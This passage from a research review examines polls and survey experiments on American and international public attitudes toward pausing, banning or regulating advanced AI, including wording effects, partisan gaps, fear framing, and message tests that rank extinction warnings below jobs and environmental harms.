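Most of the 43-point gap probably comes from whether people could choose something between stopping and doing nothing. The proposals also differ in other ways. For example, a company could have a system's safety evaluated well before anyone proved it safe. But these differences are too small to explain the gap.

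About 64% of adults would accept a pause, and between 21% and 30% prefer it to milder restrictions. The lower figures would be a better guide to what voters want if Congress were choosing between a pause and strict safety standards, and the higher figures would be better if it had already rejected every other kind of rule.

The clearest wording test in the AI Policy Institute's survey was about data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI. The survey offered a local ban on data centers twice in the same words, each time with a different alternative. 57% of voters chose the ban over allowing data centers with no AI-specific rules, but only 38%, a third fewer, chose it over allowing them under safety, security and job-protection rules.

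Agree-or-disagree questions produced the survey's highest figures. Pollsters read out a statement, and the respondent has no rival statement to compare it with. Some people also tend to agree with whatever a questioner puts to them, especially if they have not thought about the subject, a habit that survey researchers call acquiescence. In the AI Policy Institute's survey:

- 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch.
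- 84% agreed that losing control of AI is a serious risk and that Congress should make sure it is addressed.
- 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it.

None of these statements mentions a tradeoff. An off switch sounds easy to provide, but computer scientists have not settled how to guarantee one for a capable AI system. The statement about Congress also combines two claims, so people who agree with it may fear losing control of AI or may simply want Congress to pay attention. Most importantly, 82% would hold back smarter-than-human AI, almost four times the 21% who chose a temporary ban over safety standards. The two policies differ, but both would block more powerful systems until someone had shown they were safe.

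By comparison, support ranged from 62% to 78% when the institute made voters choose between oversight and a lighter approach, and from 59% to 71% when it asked them to support or oppose a single proposal. The questions covered different policies, so this was not a controlled test of question format, but the results suggest subtracting ten or twenty points from an agree-or-disagree result before comparing it with the others.

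Some people also support policies that conflict with each other. Bryson Gillette asked about each approach to advanced AI separately, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development while 64% supported an immediate pause, so at least 37% supported both. Those two are compatible if slow development follows a pause. Among people who work in AI or machine learning, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, but 52% supported unrestricted development, so some must have supported both, which is harder to reconcile.

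### Polls from organizations that want restrictions

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and the AI Policy Institute presents its poll results as evidence that voters want binding rules. An organization with a cause can make polling favor its position without inventing numbers, by choosing which policies to ask about, what people read first and which result goes in the headline. Opponents of regulation could do the same by asking about lost jobs and cheaper medicine.

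Before rating the arguments about superhuman AI, the Future of Life Institute's respondents read a description of it. The description mentioned planning that could "outmaneuver human organizations" and a belief among many researchers that AI could go from expert-level to superhuman within months or even weeks. It was not one-sided, because it also said that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics feared extreme risks. But many respondents had probably never considered the subject before, so most of what they knew about it came from the description.

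The institute emphasized that people who know more about AI want tighter safeguards. In its survey, 72% of those with high knowledge scores opposed building superhuman AI under present conditions, compared with 49% of those with low scores. But respondents scored higher if they answered that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown. People who believe those things are likely to be more worried about AI, so the score partly measures worry. People who described themselves as having advanced or expert knowledge were among the most likely to support unrestricted development, at 46%.

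The AI Policy Institute also worded its preferred option attractively. The safety standards it described would stop AI from helping to create bioweapons or evading human control, while the no-regulation option left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. Opponents of new AI laws would more likely point to existing laws on fraud and product liability, or to what new rules might cost. The 78% to 8% result therefore shows a preference for safety standards over a weak version of the case against them.

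Polls from organizations without a stake in AI regulation support some of the campaigners' findings more than others. Quinnipiac and Annenberg also found large majorities for more regulation, so that finding looks reliable. Quinnipiac's 30% result on stopping AI gives much weaker support for reading the AI Policy Institute's 64% as a demand for a pause. The institute deserves credit for publishing results that do not suit advocates of a ban and for releasing the full wording of its questions.

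### Who is more worried

Democrats are more worried than Republicans, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the question. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. YouGov (2026) found a much smaller gap in May, with 77% of Democrats, 69% of independents and 68% of Republicans saying the same. In September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

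The gap between Democrats and Republicans nearly disappears when the question is about a safeguard. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted an off switch, and 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans would hold back smarter-than-human AI until companies could control it. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support testing AI for national security risks (65% to 56%).

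One explanation is that people asked about the present pace are also judging the president. Donald Trump, a Republican, has resisted a slowdown because it might help China, so Democrats who disapprove of him have a reason to disapprove of the pace too. A question about an off switch does not involve Trump. The same reasoning would explain why 80% of Democrats but only 58% of Republicans told Annenberg that the government had done too little to regulate AI, though the Republican figure had risen from 53% in the spring.

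Women are more worried than men. In the March Quinnipiac poll, 44% of women and 32% of men were very concerned about AI. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters whether they were more excited or more concerned, 65% of women and 47% of men said they were more concerned.

Polls differ on whether older or younger people are more worried about AI. YouGov found in May that 79% of Americans aged 65 and over thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% of those under 30. The AI Policy Institute found that 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited, compared with 41% of those aged 18 to 34. But AP-NORC found that people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60. In Pew's survey, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) also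 found young adults unusually negative, with 47% of those aged 18 to 29 believing that AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier.

Differences in recruitment may be part of the reason. YouGov and the AI Policy Institute use opt-in panels, whose members sign up to take surveys online. Young people who sign up may be more comfortable with technology than others their age. AP-NORC draws its respondents from a randomly sampled panel, which should represent young adults better. The polls also ask different questions, and a young person may like AI's rapid progress but still expect it to damage society or take their first job.

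Annenberg found that heavy users of AI were only somewhat less likely than non-users to think the government had done too little to regulate it (63% compared with 71%).

### How much AI matters next to other issues

Poll questions about slowing or pausing AI don't measure how important people consider the issue compared with others, which political researchers call salience. A majority can want AI slowed down and still vote entirely on other issues, such as food prices. The AI Policy Institute found that 74% of likely voters expected AI to become a more important political issue, but this is a prediction about politics in general, which a voter could make without caring much about AI.

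The polls show more clearly which AI problems worry people most. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. The second worry includes *Terminator*-style existential risk. RealClearPolling described another survey in which 29% were most concerned about higher electricity costs from AI, 24% about blackouts and 21% about job losses.

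Electricity costs are also a major reason people oppose data centers, the AI issue voters are most likely to encounter locally. In March, 65% of adults told Quinnipiac they would oppose an AI data center in their community, and 24% would support one. Of those opposed, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found 49% opposed, but its survey offered a neutral option, which 30% chose. By October, data centers had become prominent in major midterm races, according to Ortutay and Sanders. Neither party had a clear advantage on AI as a whole, with 23% of adults trusting the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusting the Republicans more, and 39% trusting neither.

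## Do frightening frames and film images make people want AI restricted?

Frightening messages make people less favorable toward AI but have much less effect on support for government regulation. Pictures of the Terminator and other film villains have shown no clear effect on their own. Few experiments have measured support for a pause or a ban, but in one student project, a frightening article raised support for a pause.

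### What a poll cannot show

People who fear AI tend to want it controlled. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States to choose between pairs of hypothetical regulations (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They chose regulations that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. Respondents favored safety in all seven countries, although the difference in China could have been due to chance. The preference was strongest among people who saw AI as risky.

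A link between fear of AI and support for safety rules does not show that the fear causes the support. Some people are cautious about everything, and they may fear AI and like rules for that reason. The influence can also run in reverse, since someone who already wants technology companies restricted may find stories about dangerous AI easier to believe. Lundgren and Tallberg randomly varied the regulations to measure which features people prefer, but they could not randomly vary how frightened each person was.

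A survey experiment comes closer to doing that. Researchers randomly assign people to see either a frightening message or, in the control group, a neutral message or none at all. If the groups are large, they should contain similar shares of worriers, Republicans, science-fiction fans and people with any other trait, including traits the researchers didn't ask about. If the groups then give different answers, the message is the most likely reason.

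Small differences can also arise by chance, so researchers calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one they found. By convention, they call a result statistically significant if that would happen less than 5% of the time.

### Pictures of film villains

Bingaman and colleagues ran their experiment on 1,936 American adults in March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Everyone read a short definition of AI as the ability of machines to make decisions much as humans do. Chance then decided what else each person saw:

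- **Text:** nothing more, a sentence in the social progress frame, a sentence in the Pandora's box frame, or both sentences. The Pandora's box sentence warned that AI "could spell the end of humanity".
- **Pictures:** none, two virtual assistants (Amazon's Echo Dot and the logo of Apple's Siri), two friendly-looking personal robots, or film villains. The villains were a Terminator robot, the Skynet logo and Ultron, the murderous AI from a 2015 *Avengers* film.

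Four texts and four sets of pictures made 16 combinations, with about 120 people in each. Participants then rated their support for developing AI, publicly funding AI research and banning AI altogether. The researchers reversed the ban ratings and averaged all three into a score from 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support).

The text made a small difference. People who read only the progress sentence scored 2.59 on average, and people who read only the Pandora's box sentence scored 2.41. The gap is statistically significant but less than 5% of the scale. Neither group differed significantly from people who read no extra sentence, who scored 2.50, so the experiment does not show that the frightening Pandora's box sentence lowers support by itself.

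The pictures made no clear difference on average. Chance alone would produce differences this large between the four picture groups about a quarter of the time.

Two other results from the same experiment seem to contradict this. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who read the progress sentence and saw Alexa and Siri, and lowest, at 2.22, among people who read the Pandora's box sentence and saw the film villains. The gap of 0.48 can't be attributed to the pictures alone, because the two groups also read different sentences. Isolating the effect of the villains would require comparing people who saw them with people who saw no picture, where both groups had read the Pandora's box sentence. Bingaman and colleagues did not report a test of that difference.

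The gap also looks large because it compares the highest and lowest of 16 group averages. With 120 people per group and answers that varied this widely, those two averages would typically differ by about 0.3 by chance, even if the texts and pictures had no effect.

Chance probably does not explain the whole result, because the researchers found a significant interaction, meaning that the effect of the pictures depended on the text beside them. Pictures of villains may well have strengthened the effect of the frightening sentence. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people needed a sentence to know what to conclude from a picture of Ultron. This is plausible, but the test does not show which pairings produced the interaction or how much the villains added.

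The average may also mask opposite reactions, because the effect of the pictures differed between men and women. The paper does not report which group the villains put off.

The score is a bigger problem for measuring support for restrictions, because only one of its three parts is about a restriction and the paper gives no separate result for that part. A person whose score fell may have wanted AI banned, or may just have become less willing to spend public money on research.

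#### Killer robots

Campaigners against autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and critics accused them of using the name to scare people. To test the name's effect, political scientist Charli Carpenter asked 500 Americans about "autonomous weapons" and another 500 about "killer robots". Carpenter reported on the blog Duck of Minerva that there was almost no difference between the groups in how many people opposed the weapons or supported a campaign to ban them.

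Carpenter and Kevin Young later described a second test in Good Authority, probably from the same survey. Half of the 1,000 Americans surveyed said which science-fiction films and shows they had seen and then gave their views on the weapons, while the other half did so in the reverse order. Reminding people of the films first had no significant effect overall. It was associated with stronger opposition among people who had seen the most science fiction, but researchers who examine enough subgroups will often find an apparent effect in one of them by chance.

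These results may understate how much film imagery can affect opinions of AI in general. A machine that decides whom to kill is frightening whatever it is called, so calling it a "killer robot" adds little. The same phrase could have more effect in a story about office software, though readers would also be more likely to find it absurd.

#### A lifetime of films

An experiment can measure the added effect of showing people a picture of the Terminator, but not the effect decades of such films have already had, because everyone in the control group grew up with them.

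Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, looked for longer-lasting effects by interviewing 1,205 of the participants from 2020 again six months later. In the first interview, they had asked people what came to mind first when they thought about AI. About 11% mentioned science fiction, but only 35 of the 1,936 named the Terminator or Skynet. Far more just said "robots" or "computers".

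Over the six months, frequent viewers of science fiction did not, on average, become more or less supportive of AI than other people. But heavier viewing went with a less favorable change in opinion among people who often talked about technology with friends and family, and with a more favorable change among people who often followed technology news. Because people chose what to watch and whom to talk to, this evidence is correlational, like a poll's. Still, it is harder to argue that the films are a main source of opposition to AI when the people who watched the most science fiction were no less supportive than anyone else in the first interview. If the films were a main source, one would expect those viewers to be less supportive.

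### What a whole article does

A single sentence frames an issue only weakly. In May 2024, other researchers had Americans read mock articles of just over 400 words, which are closer to real news. One group of 877 read about the risks of AI, another group of 829 read about its benefits, and a control group of 1,330 read only a one-sentence definition.

The two articles covered the same subjects, including jobs, health care, public safety and education. On education, the positive article promised lessons tailored to each student, while the negative one warned that students might never learn to write and would spend more time with devices than with teachers. Participants then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how much each article changed the average answer compared with the control group.

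| Question | Negative article | Positive article |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be good for jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life? | −0.80 | +0.40 |
| Do you support the further development of AI? | −0.67 | +0.24 |
| How important is it for the federal government to regulate that development? | +0.21 | No significant change |
| Should scientists understand all future problems before releasing more AI applications? | +0.31 | No significant change |

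A drop of 0.67 in opinion of AI is equivalent to two in three readers moving one step down the scale and the rest not moving. The change on regulation is equivalent to about one in five moving one step up. The negative article therefore changed people's opinion of AI about three times as much as their opinion of regulation.

The figure of 0.67 may be wrong. The published text repeats both articles' results exactly for another question, about whether the benefits of AI outweigh the risks. This could be a coincidence or a copying error. Either way, the negative article clearly made people gloomier, since their expectations for jobs, health care and the other subjects fell even further.

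The small effect on regulation has at least two possible explanations. Many people may have thought regulation important before they read anything, which would leave little room for the average to rise. The large majorities for more regulation in national polls make this likely. The question also named the federal government, and many people who have just read about AI's dangers will still doubt that it can deal with them.

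The statement about scientists is closer to an actual restriction. It expresses a strong form of the precautionary principle, the idea that a technology that might do grave harm should be held back until it is better understood. Taken literally, it would stop nearly every release, because nobody can foresee every problem a technology will cause. The negative article raised agreement by 0.31, somewhat more than it raised support for regulation, but the statement didn't mention any downside to waiting.

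People who read the positive article became more supportive of developing AI and no less convinced that the government should regulate it. A company that advertises the medical benefits of AI might therefore increase support for building it without reducing support for regulation.

A flaw in the experiment weakens the comparison with the control group. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. This removed more impatient people from the article groups than from the control group, which partly undoes the random assignment. Comparing the two article groups avoids most of this problem. Their support for development differed by 0.91, so the choice of article mattered a good deal.

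A more serious limit is that the negative article combined many risks, including surveillance, serious errors and harm from unfeeling robots. The experiment shows that bad news about AI changes opinions, but not how much of the change, if any, came from the more frightening passages. It also did not test a warning of extinction on its own.

#### Bad news about electricity

Worry about AI's energy use, which is unlike the threats in *Terminator* films, produces a similar result. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave some of their 2,142 American participants a short text about how much energy AI uses. Others read about how AI can save energy, and a control group read neither text. Participants answered on a scale from −100 to 100.

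The negative text lowered people's view of AI's effect on the environment by 29 points but raised their support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5 points, from an average of about 42. The two experiments used different scales, but in both, the negative message moved beliefs about AI by around 14% of the scale's length and support for regulation by around 3%.

The result on regulation is also fragile. Brodeur and colleagues had announced in advance that they expected an increase, and used a test that counts only increases. Under the more common test, which allows for a change in either direction, the result would have fallen just outside the usual 5% limit for statistical significance.

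The text about energy also made people about 10 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general, so bad news about one subject evidently affects views on others. A group that reads about extinction may therefore turn against AI simply because it has read something negative. To find out whether extinction has a special effect, researchers need to compare it with another danger, as *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) did when it ranked messages and placed existential risk last.

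### Warnings of catastrophe

The student project comes closest to testing whether existential framing makes people want AI development stopped. It randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three articles explained that future AI systems might cause a catastrophe, either through human misuse or by getting out of control. The fearful version covered only the dangers, the hopeful version stressed promising work on preventing them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope.

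Participants then said whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. The question summarized opinions on both sides. The frightening article raised support the most.

Another question was about a federal agency that would regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support for it, and the differences between them were not significant. If anything, the hopeful article did slightly better. Its readers found it more credible and were more likely to think regulation would work.

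A frightening message may therefore build support for some restrictions more than others. A pause makes sense to alarmed people because it is meant to stop what alarms them. But a regulator appeals only to people who think it could succeed, and an article that presents the situation as nearly hopeless gives readers little reason to think so.

This is only one experiment, and the student who ran it acknowledged its weaknesses. The student wrote just one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results. The project also tested many outcomes without firm predictions, which makes a chance finding more likely. The evidence that hope and fear explain the results is weaker still, because only the articles were randomly assigned, not people's feelings about them.

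Even among people who read the fearful article, only 9% gave the risk the highest possible rating, compared with 2% in the control group.

Newer experiments on support for regulation do not all deal with catastrophe. Researchers scheduled *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment about jobs and income, for June 2026. They planned to randomly assign people to different videos and then measure their support for rules on AI.

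#### Estimates of the risk

Other researchers have tested whether arguments change people's estimates of the risk of extinction. A person can think extinction more likely and still oppose a pause, so this answers only part of the question. But if arguments barely change the estimates, they are unlikely to change opinions about restrictions by making people expect disaster.

In an informal test, two writers on AI risk asked roughly 570 Americans how likely advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. The average answer was 24%, but half the participants said 11% or less. Each person then read one of eleven short arguments and gave a new estimate.

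The first, small round listed counterarguments under each argument. In that round, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them, even though many of them called the argument fairly compelling. In the main round, which had 500 people and no counterarguments, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% kept them the same. The average rose by only about 1.3 percentage points.

One of the eleven arguments was a decoy claiming only that AI might contribute a lot to music. Participants rated it the third most compelling argument that AI might threaten humanity. Some participants probably meant only that they found the claim about music convincing. This is a good reason to distrust any survey that asks people how persuasive they found a message.

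The arguments that raised risk estimates most were about people misusing powerful tools and ordinary human activity getting out of control. Arguments about machines as a rival species, closer to the plot of *The Terminator*, did less well. But only about 45 people read each argument in the main round, so the order could easily change if the study were repeated. An argument from expert opinion did worst. It may have backfired because it implied that experts put the risk at around 5%, lower than many participants' own estimates.

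Longer and more vivid material seems to have a larger effect. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes a survey in which 500 American and Dutch people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century. They then read or watched a real news item, such as a CNN segment about Stephen Hawking's warnings, and answered again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had more effect than articles.

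The survey had no control group, though, and everyone answered the same question twice within a short time. People asked this way can usually guess which answer the researchers hope for, and some will give it. The Observatory also campaigns to raise awareness of these risks, so it had an interest in showing that the news items worked.

#### The Harvard book talk

The same problems affect the survey of the Harvard book talk in March 2026, in which the typical estimate seemed to jump. Soares argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then discussed this with him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

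*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes an event that about 180 people attended, 89 of whom completed matching surveys before and after. The median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

The 20-point rise in the median, from 50% to 70%, overstates the change. People chose from ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, and 50% and 70% are the midpoints of two neighboring ranges. The median can jump from one range to the next when only a few people switch. Most of the audience (61%) stayed in the same range, while 29 people moved up and 6 moved down. The average estimate rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, which is close to the change in the Observatory's survey.

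The audience was also unusual because its members had chosen to spend an evening hearing about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Soares co-wrote the paper with Kestin, and the survey evaluated Soares's own talk. No comparison group heard a different talk, and some people may have raised their answers because the occasion seemed to call for it, even though the survey was anonymous.

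Survey respondents were told to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", so they estimated what would happen without restrictions. They were not asked whether they wanted any.

#### Experts

People who work in AI may be harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students and randomly gave each of them one of four texts. Three were warnings: an argument by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older essay on dangerous technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a vivid scenario of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *Wired* article about AI that did not mention extinction.

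Opinions shifted slightly toward concern, but not significantly, and the vivid scenario changed them no more than the *Wired* article did. Field suggests that experts hold firm worldviews, with some seeing AI as a tool and others as an agent that people may not be able to control. That may be right, but only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so the experiment would have missed anything except a large effect.

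### Repetition, time and competing messages

All of these people encountered one message, or several in a single evening. Someone who follows the news may hear the same warning dozens of times from different people. Repetition could strengthen the effect, or people could get used to the warning and stop reacting.

The Harvard survey hints that the effect wears off. After the talk, 60% of people who had previously heard only a little about the arguments raised their estimates, compared with 22% of those who had heard a great deal and none of the ten self-described experts. Before the talk, the people who knew the arguments well were no more worried than the newcomers, though they should have been if each exposure added to the last. This evidence is weak because the audience chose to attend and rated their own familiarity only after the talk.

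How long the effects last is also unknown, because people in the experiments usually gave their opinions within minutes of seeing the message. A difference of 0.21 on a seven-point scale might disappear within a day or last until an election.

Researchers can test whether these effects last by interviewing the same people again later. Brewer and colleagues did so after six months, but they analyzed changes in opinion using people's media habits and backgrounds, without including which sentence or pictures each person had seen in March. The Existential Risk Observatory cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, but it did not test whether the effects of its own news items did.

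In public debate, warnings about AI also tend to draw replies. The limited evidence on competing messages mostly suggests that a reply weakens the warning. In the 2020 experiment, people who read both sentences scored 2.55, between the groups that read only one, but did not differ significantly from either group. In the informal test, counterarguments seem to have turned the small rise in risk estimates into a fall. In *From Skynet to Siri* (2018), an experiment on university students, an article with both the social progress and Pandora's box frames left readers with stronger positive emotions but had no discernible effect on their opinions of AI.

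In a real debate, people also know who is speaking and may trust one side more than the other. Brodeur and colleagues attributed some of their texts to a scientist and others to a journalist, and found that the attribution made almost no difference. None of these experiments compared the same warning from speakers who might have more influence, such as a political party leader or the head of an AI company.

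## Which warnings about AI move people to act?

When researchers have people compare warnings about AI, warnings about human extinction usually come at or near the bottom, below those about jobs, children, scams or the environment. But most of these tests measured only what people said, and far fewer people act on a warning than agree with it.

### From agreement to action

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, measured how many people act on their opinions about AI and automation. In October and November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some participants read a political message, and the rest formed a control group. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign one of three Change.org petitions. Across the whole sample, about 43% said they would sign,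 but only about 3% of the sample did so after the survey gave them a link to the petition they had chosen.

There was roughly one signature for every 14 people who promised to sign. The polling company did not let the researchers offer the link when people made that promise, so some may have lost interest by the end. But the gap is far too large to count a promise as an action.

The messages were fictitious statements by a politician about the economic effects of AI. A statement warning of fewer jobs and worse working conditions raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, but had no significant effect on how many were willing to sign a petition. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 people again about two months later, the statements no longer had a detectable effect on policy opinions.

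Politicians can safely ignore an opinion if nobody acts on it, so salience matters to them. Suppose 80 of every 100 voters favor safety tests for AI and 20 oppose them, but only one supporter and four opponents would switch their vote over the issue. A politician would lose four votes by siding with the majority and only one by siding with the minority. Campaigners for safety tests would then gain more by making existing supporters care more about the issue than by winning over new ones.

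Battiston and colleagues think their results help explain why political parties have said little about AI. Parties look for subjects that divide voters, but the optimistic and balanced statements made people who were willing to sign a petition more likely to choose the balanced petition. Politicians also don't yet know which voters will lose from AI.

In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI, surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. According to *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Yet 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on human relationships. People seem to have worried about AI mostly because they thought it would make familiar problems worse. In a Swedish follow-up a year later, the think tank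 Futurion (2026) found even more pessimism, especially about disinformation and unemployment.

To find the people most likely to act, the foundation also sorted respondents into 20 groups by attitude. One promising group, which it called Tech-Positive Urbanites, uses AI heavily and trusts it more than most people do. But its members also protest more often than average, and are twice as likely to say that AI could soon do almost everything in their job.

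### The Seismic Foundation's message test

On October 20 and 21, 2025, the foundation and its partners tested which warnings would make Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. The 1,063 respondents then compared the messages by a method called best-worst scaling:

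1. The survey displayed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random.
2. The respondent picked the most compelling message and the least compelling one.
3. The respondent did the same with new sets of four, 15 times in all.
4. The researchers compared how often people had picked each message as best and as worst.

Each person saw 15 sets of four messages drawn from a list of 18, so they saw each message about 3.3 times. Across the whole survey, each message appeared about 3,500 times. The simplest score is the number of times people picked a message as best minus the number of times they picked it as worst, divided by the number of times it appeared. If people picked at random, every message would score about zero. As an invented example, suppose people picked a message about jobs as best 1,225 times and as worst 525 times. Its score would be 700 ÷ 3,500, or 0.20. A message about extinction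 with 560 best picks and 1,120 worst picks would score −0.16.

Making people choose between warnings prevents them from calling every danger very important, as they can when a pollster asks about each one separately. Jobs scored highest, followed by children, and existential risk scored lowest. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, while people more often picked inequality and mental health as least persuasive.

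The three messages about children all scored similarly, so that theme's success did not depend on one good message. But much of the mental health theme's low score came from a single message, in which someone says AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme would have averaged about zero. Each theme had only three messages, so one awkwardly worded message about extinction could have lowered that theme's score in a similar way.

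In the paper's detailed results, existential risk ranked worst or second-worst in most demographic groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The paper's summary instead says that it did worst in every group.

The scores are not evidence that any message made people more willing to act, because the study had no control group and nobody had to sign or send anything. The scores are also relative. Every set produces one best pick and one worst pick, so the 18 scores average zero however persuasive the messages are, and the jobs message could have come first even if none of them moved anyone.

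Participants in the foundation's focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs may therefore do better than other messages in a comparison without leading many people to write to Congress.

The four people who wrote the paper have a stake in its conclusions. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, which describes its purpose in *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) as "making responsible AI a human priority". The others work for the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They want public pressure for regulation, and their paper recommends the kind of messaging that campaign organizations produce. But they also believe that AI could cause human extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want warnings about extinction to fail.

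### Why might extinction be a weak message?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* offers three psychological explanations:

- **Avoiding thoughts of death.** People who are reminded that they will die tend to defend their existing beliefs and dismiss the reminder. A slogan about everyone dying might attract attention and then provoke this reaction.
- **Misjudging exponential growth.** People underestimate how fast repeated doubling adds up. If an AI system's abilities doubled every six months, they would grow about a thousandfold in five years, but most people would guess a much smaller number. Forecasts of rapid AI progress may therefore seem absurd.
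- **Lack of personal reference.** People remember and respond to information that they can connect with their own lives. Most people have had a job or know a child, but nobody has lived through a takeover by machines.

The message test does not directly test any of these explanations, which the paper acknowledges are inferred from research on other subjects. Testing the second explanation, for example, would require measuring how well each person understands exponential growth and checking whether those who understand it better respond more strongly to warnings of extinction.

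Some results fit the explanations poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, yet they did better than messages about inequality. People aged 65 and over, most of whom have retired, were among the most responsive to warnings about jobs. Among people without children, messages about children were the second most persuasive. If personal reference explains the ranking, it must include concern for other people's lives as well as one's own.

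A simpler explanation is that people do not believe the warning. The paper cites surveys in which the public considered an AI catastrophe unlikely, and people have little reason to sign a petition against something they do not expect. Others may believe the warning but doubt that a petition would help. Either would explain why extinction came last, even if people have no special reluctance to think about death.

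### Other rankings

In October 2025, 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 possible problems with AI, according to *Study Report*, which Travis M. wrote for Clearer Thinking. Misinformation ranked first, followed by scams, authoritarian control and job losses. Superintelligence, or superhuman AI, ranked thirteenth.

Participants were, on average, at least "somewhat concerned" about the item in thirteenth place, and about every other item except the possible suffering of AI systems themselves. The top three concerns scored clearly above nearly all the others, but many of the remaining scores were too close to rank reliably. The list left out children's access to inappropriate content, so the study cannot be used to check the strong result for children in the Seismic test.

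About half the participants also read a longer description of each problem, with examples. The one for superintelligence ended with the possible extinction of all life on earth. On average, the longer descriptions raised concern by only 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 4, which could easily be due to chance, so adding detail does not seem to make people much more concerned.

About 43% of participants were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and only 2.4% were more concerned about their own lives. This is further evidence that a warning does not have to threaten people personally to move them to act.

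A British experiment in March 2026 came closer to measuring action. The Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms and then measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder who wants campaigners to lead with other harms, reports that environmental damage scored 100 on the lab's index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The index presumably sets the strongest harm at 100, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act.

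| Test | What people judged | What came top | Where extinction or superintelligence came |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, October 2025 | Which messages would make them act | Jobs, then children | Last of 6 themes |
| Travis M., October 2025 | How concerned they were | Misinformation, scams, authoritarian control | 13th of 16 problems |
| Social Change Lab, March 2026, from *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* | How willing they were to act | Environmental damage | Last |

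More than a quarter of the British participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study. This was much higher than the 3% who signed on Change.org, perhaps because the participants had just spent time reading about harms. The essay gives only the total, so it is unclear which harm led the most people to sign. The lab designed the research to help campaigners. In its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, it promised them evidence on closing a "mobilization gap" between concern and participation.

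The AI harm that worries people most may not be the one they are most willing to act on. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) describes research by the same lab in which AI-enabled warfare caused the greatest concern, but environmental damage produced the most willingness to act. This may be because people can object to a data center at a council meeting but have no similar way to stop an autonomous drone.

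The essay illustrates this difference with two campaigns. PauseAI, which campaigns on the risk of extinction, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. In one small Pennsylvania town, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a data center, and the project was dropped. The comparison favors the petition, because signing takes a few seconds and attending a protest takes most of a day. Still, the petitioners had a specific building to oppose and a local authority that could block it.

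Another doubtful claim in the essay is that the Seismic Foundation found concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which draws on the foundation's own survey, describes such concern as steady at around 60%.

### Why do some surveys put extinction first?

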